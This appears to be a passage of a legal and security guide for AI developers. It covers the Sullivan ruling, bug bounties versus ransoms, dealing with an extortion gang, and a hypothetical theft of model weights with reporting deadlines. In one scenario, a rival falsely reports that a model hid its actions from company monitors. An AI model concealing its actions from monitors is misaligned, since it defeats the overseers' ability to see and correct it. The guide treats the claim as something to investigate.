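### The 2025 appeal ruling

The federal appeals court for the western states upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion in November. Sullivan argued that the nondisclosure agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. Judge McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, answered that access is authorized only if the hacker has permission at the time. McKeown added that an agreement meant to legalize the hack would have described it accurately.

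Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether a person without such a duty can obstruct an agency by staying silent. Uber admitted that it had a duty, and the court was certain that the jury had found Sullivan willfully caused Uber to break it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an executive at an AI developer who withheld information that the developer had a duty to give a federal agency.

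Sullivan's remaining objection to the jury instructions was that they should have required jurors to find a specific link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The appeals court said its precedent ruled this out. Sullivan told the Supreme Court that other appeals courts disagree, but on 29 June 2026 it declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026). The refusal leaves his conviction in place but does not settle the question for the rest of the country.

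### How an honest bug bounty differs

An honest bounty program sets its rules before anyone looks for flaws. Researchers know which systems they may test, take only the data they need to prove a flaw, and are paid on a published scale. The agreement accurately describes what happened and leaves them free to talk to the authorities. Uber's $100,000 payment over its 2016 hack was by far its largest bounty, and its program was not meant to cover the theft of sensitive data, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Uber’s Ex-Security Chief With Deliberately Concealing 2016 Hacking* (2020).

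The court left open whether a bounty program can give researchers legal permission in advance, but it explained why permission can't be retroactive. If it could be, hackers could steal data first and then demand a change in the program's terms as part of the ransom. A company could also withdraw permission after the fact and turn an honest researcher into a criminal.

Cases are harder when a researcher accidentally goes beyond what the rules allow, for example by opening a folder that turns out to contain customers' conversations. A developer can still pay for the discovery if the researcher reports the mistake, deletes the data and threatens nobody. The developer should record the mistake accurately and make any report the law requires. The payment becomes a ransom if the researcher asks for more money to keep quiet.

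### Negotiating with Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters

Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters often tells regulators and journalists about a theft while its ransom demand is still pending. In the earlier ransom formula, this puts the probability that the secret comes out anyway close to 1, so paying does little to keep it secret. The gang also floods inboxes, threatens executives' families and makes hoax emergency calls.

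*Harassment, Scare Tactics, & Why Victims Should Never Pay ShinyHunters*, an advisory from the security firm Unit 221B, recommends that victims refuse quickly and politely once they have assessed the situation. The firm argues that long talks mark a victim as compliant and invite more pressure. It bases this partly on guides that circulate in the Com, the loose online network that ShinyHunters' members come from. These guides teach people to extort children and to treat each act of compliance as a reason for another demand.

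That is indirect evidence about how the gang treats companies that pay. A commenter on the Krebs on Security article fairly objected that nobody had publicly shown that the gang habitually breaks its agreements. Unit 221B also sells help with such incidents, and the gang has repeatedly threatened its research director.

In May 2026 Instructure, the company behind the school software Canvas, reached an agreement with hackers who had stolen data from thousands of schools and universities. The Hacker News (2026) described it as a ransom payment. Instructure declined to say whether it had paid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Educational system Canvas says it reached a deal with hackers* (2026). The company said the hackers had returned the data and supplied "digital shred logs". Such logs can show at most what happened to one copy, and Instructure accepted that there was no guarantee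 of deletion.

Refusing to pay also has risks. After a payment deadline passed in October 2025, the gang reportedly leaked data from six companies (Unit 42). But it doesn't carry out every threat. In September 2026 it said it would not publish data stolen from the FBI and called the affair a "marketing campaign" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ShinyHunters says it won't publish FBI data*).

Covington argues that paying a ransom might prevent lawsuits, because some US courts let people sue over a breach once their data appears on the dark web. Paying would help only if the criminals then kept the data private, and it would do little for a developer whose main loss is its model weights.

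A single refusal is probably the best response to this gang, but Unit 221B does not give the same advice for every ransomware group. A short exchange with a more disciplined group may produce proof of the theft or a few extra days, which the developer can use to meet its reporting duties.

### A threat over stolen weights

Suppose a large frontier developer in California is listed on a US stock exchange and has signed the EU Code. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, it gets a message from someone who claims to have stolen the weights of a model it offers in the United States and Europe. The sender demands $5 million by 9:00 on Thursday and threatens to report the developer to Cal OES, the EU's AI Office and the SEC if it doesn't pay.

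| Time | What the developer knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | Only what the message claims | Saves the message, stops log deletion and starts a decision record |
| 10:00 | Nothing more | Moves to a clean channel, calls its lawyers and lists its duties |
| 12:00 | A staff account copied a very large file on Sunday night | Locks the account, removes its registered devices and calls the FBI |
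| 14:00 | The copied file contained the weights | Asks the sender for proof |
| 17:00 | The sender has the file | Tells the chief executive and the board |
| Wednesday 10:00 | No sign of injury or misuse | Decides that the theft is material to investors |
| 15:00 | No change | Sends short notices to the AI Office and Cal OES |
| Thursday 8:00 | The sender repeats the demand | Refuses in one line and briefs staff, customers and partners |

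To test the claim, the developer picks ten random sections of the weights file and asks for a hash of each. Someone who held only half the file would have all ten sections about once in 1,000 tries. Before asking, the developer locks the account, because an intruder who still had access could look up the answers.

Under SB 53, the developer does not have to file an incident report with California on these facts, because the theft has injured nobody. Read literally, the law's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not apply even if the thief were about to use the model to hurt people, because nobody has been hurt yet. A developer that saw such a danger should call the authorities anyway.

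The threat to tell Cal OES has some force, however. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights, and it must follow that framework. If the framework required two people to approve any copying of weights, but the stolen account could copy them alone, the developer has broken the law even though it need not report the theft. If the developer voluntarily notifies Cal OES, the sender can no longer tell the state first. The notice may also prompt an investigation, but the developer should expect one anyway once the theft is public.

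The EU Code gives the developer five days to report the theft of weights. If the developer counts from the first message to be cautious, the deadline is 9:00 on Sunday, so Wednesday's notice is early. If the thief also took Europeans' personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline could fall at 9:00 on Friday.

The developer decided on Wednesday that the theft was material, so it must file a public report with the SEC by the following Tuesday unless the US Attorney General approves a delay. An unlisted developer with no other SEC reporting duties would not have to file.

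By Thursday morning the regulators in Brussels and Sacramento know about the theft, and the SEC filing is not yet due. The sender can still sell or publish the weights, whether or not the developer pays. The developer should assume that somebody will run the model without its safeguards, and tell the government which dangerous tasks the model can help with.

### A false report from a rival

Suppose Cal OES asks a developer about an anonymous report that arrived two days before a launch. According to the report, a model hid its actions from the company's monitors on 3 March. A rival invented the story, but the developer doesn't know that.

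The developer should secure the logs for that date and have someone outside the launch team check them. That person should also look for similar events on nearby dates, since an honest witness could have misremembered the date. If the search finds nothing, the developer can give Cal OES a short account of what it searched and offer to let officials inspect the logs. The developer has no legal duty to delay the launch over an unsupported allegation, but it should delay it if the check finds a real problem.

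The most likely mistake is to call the report malicious before investigating it. Another is to try to identify its author, such as by having managers ask who was in the office on a certain date, because the author may be an employee. If proof of a rival's involvement emerges later, the developer can give it to the agency.

### Rehearsals, decision rights and retaliation

Covington recommends testing response plans in a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. It also suggests checking insurance and getting to know lawyers, specialists and police before an incident happens. A useful exercise includes setbacks, such as a general counsel who is on a plane or a first report that turns out to be false. The developer should time how long staff take to find the right reporting form and to establish whether a file has left the network.

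The developer should also decide in advance who can shut down a system, file a report or approve a payment, and name a deputy for each. Nobody should decide alone how to handle an incident that could expose their own mistakes. Sullivan had testified about Uber's security ten days before the hacker wrote, so he had a strong personal reason to keep the breach quiet. Investigators should report every serious threat directly to the general counsel and a board member.

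Disagreement can use up the time before a deadline. A sensible default is to send the short notice 12 hours before it is due unless a named lawyer records a reason to withhold it. The regulator will receive some unnecessary notices, but the developer will miss fewer deadlines.

The plan should forbid retaliation against anyone who reports a concern, not just the staff whom SB 53 protects. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate through dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, bad evaluations or a hostile workplace. A developer could most easily break this ban by accident while investigating an intrusion, because investigators read staff accounts and may find an employee's messages to a regulator. The developer should limit the search to signs of the intrusion and have an outside lawyer seal anything that identifies a whistleblower before managers see it.
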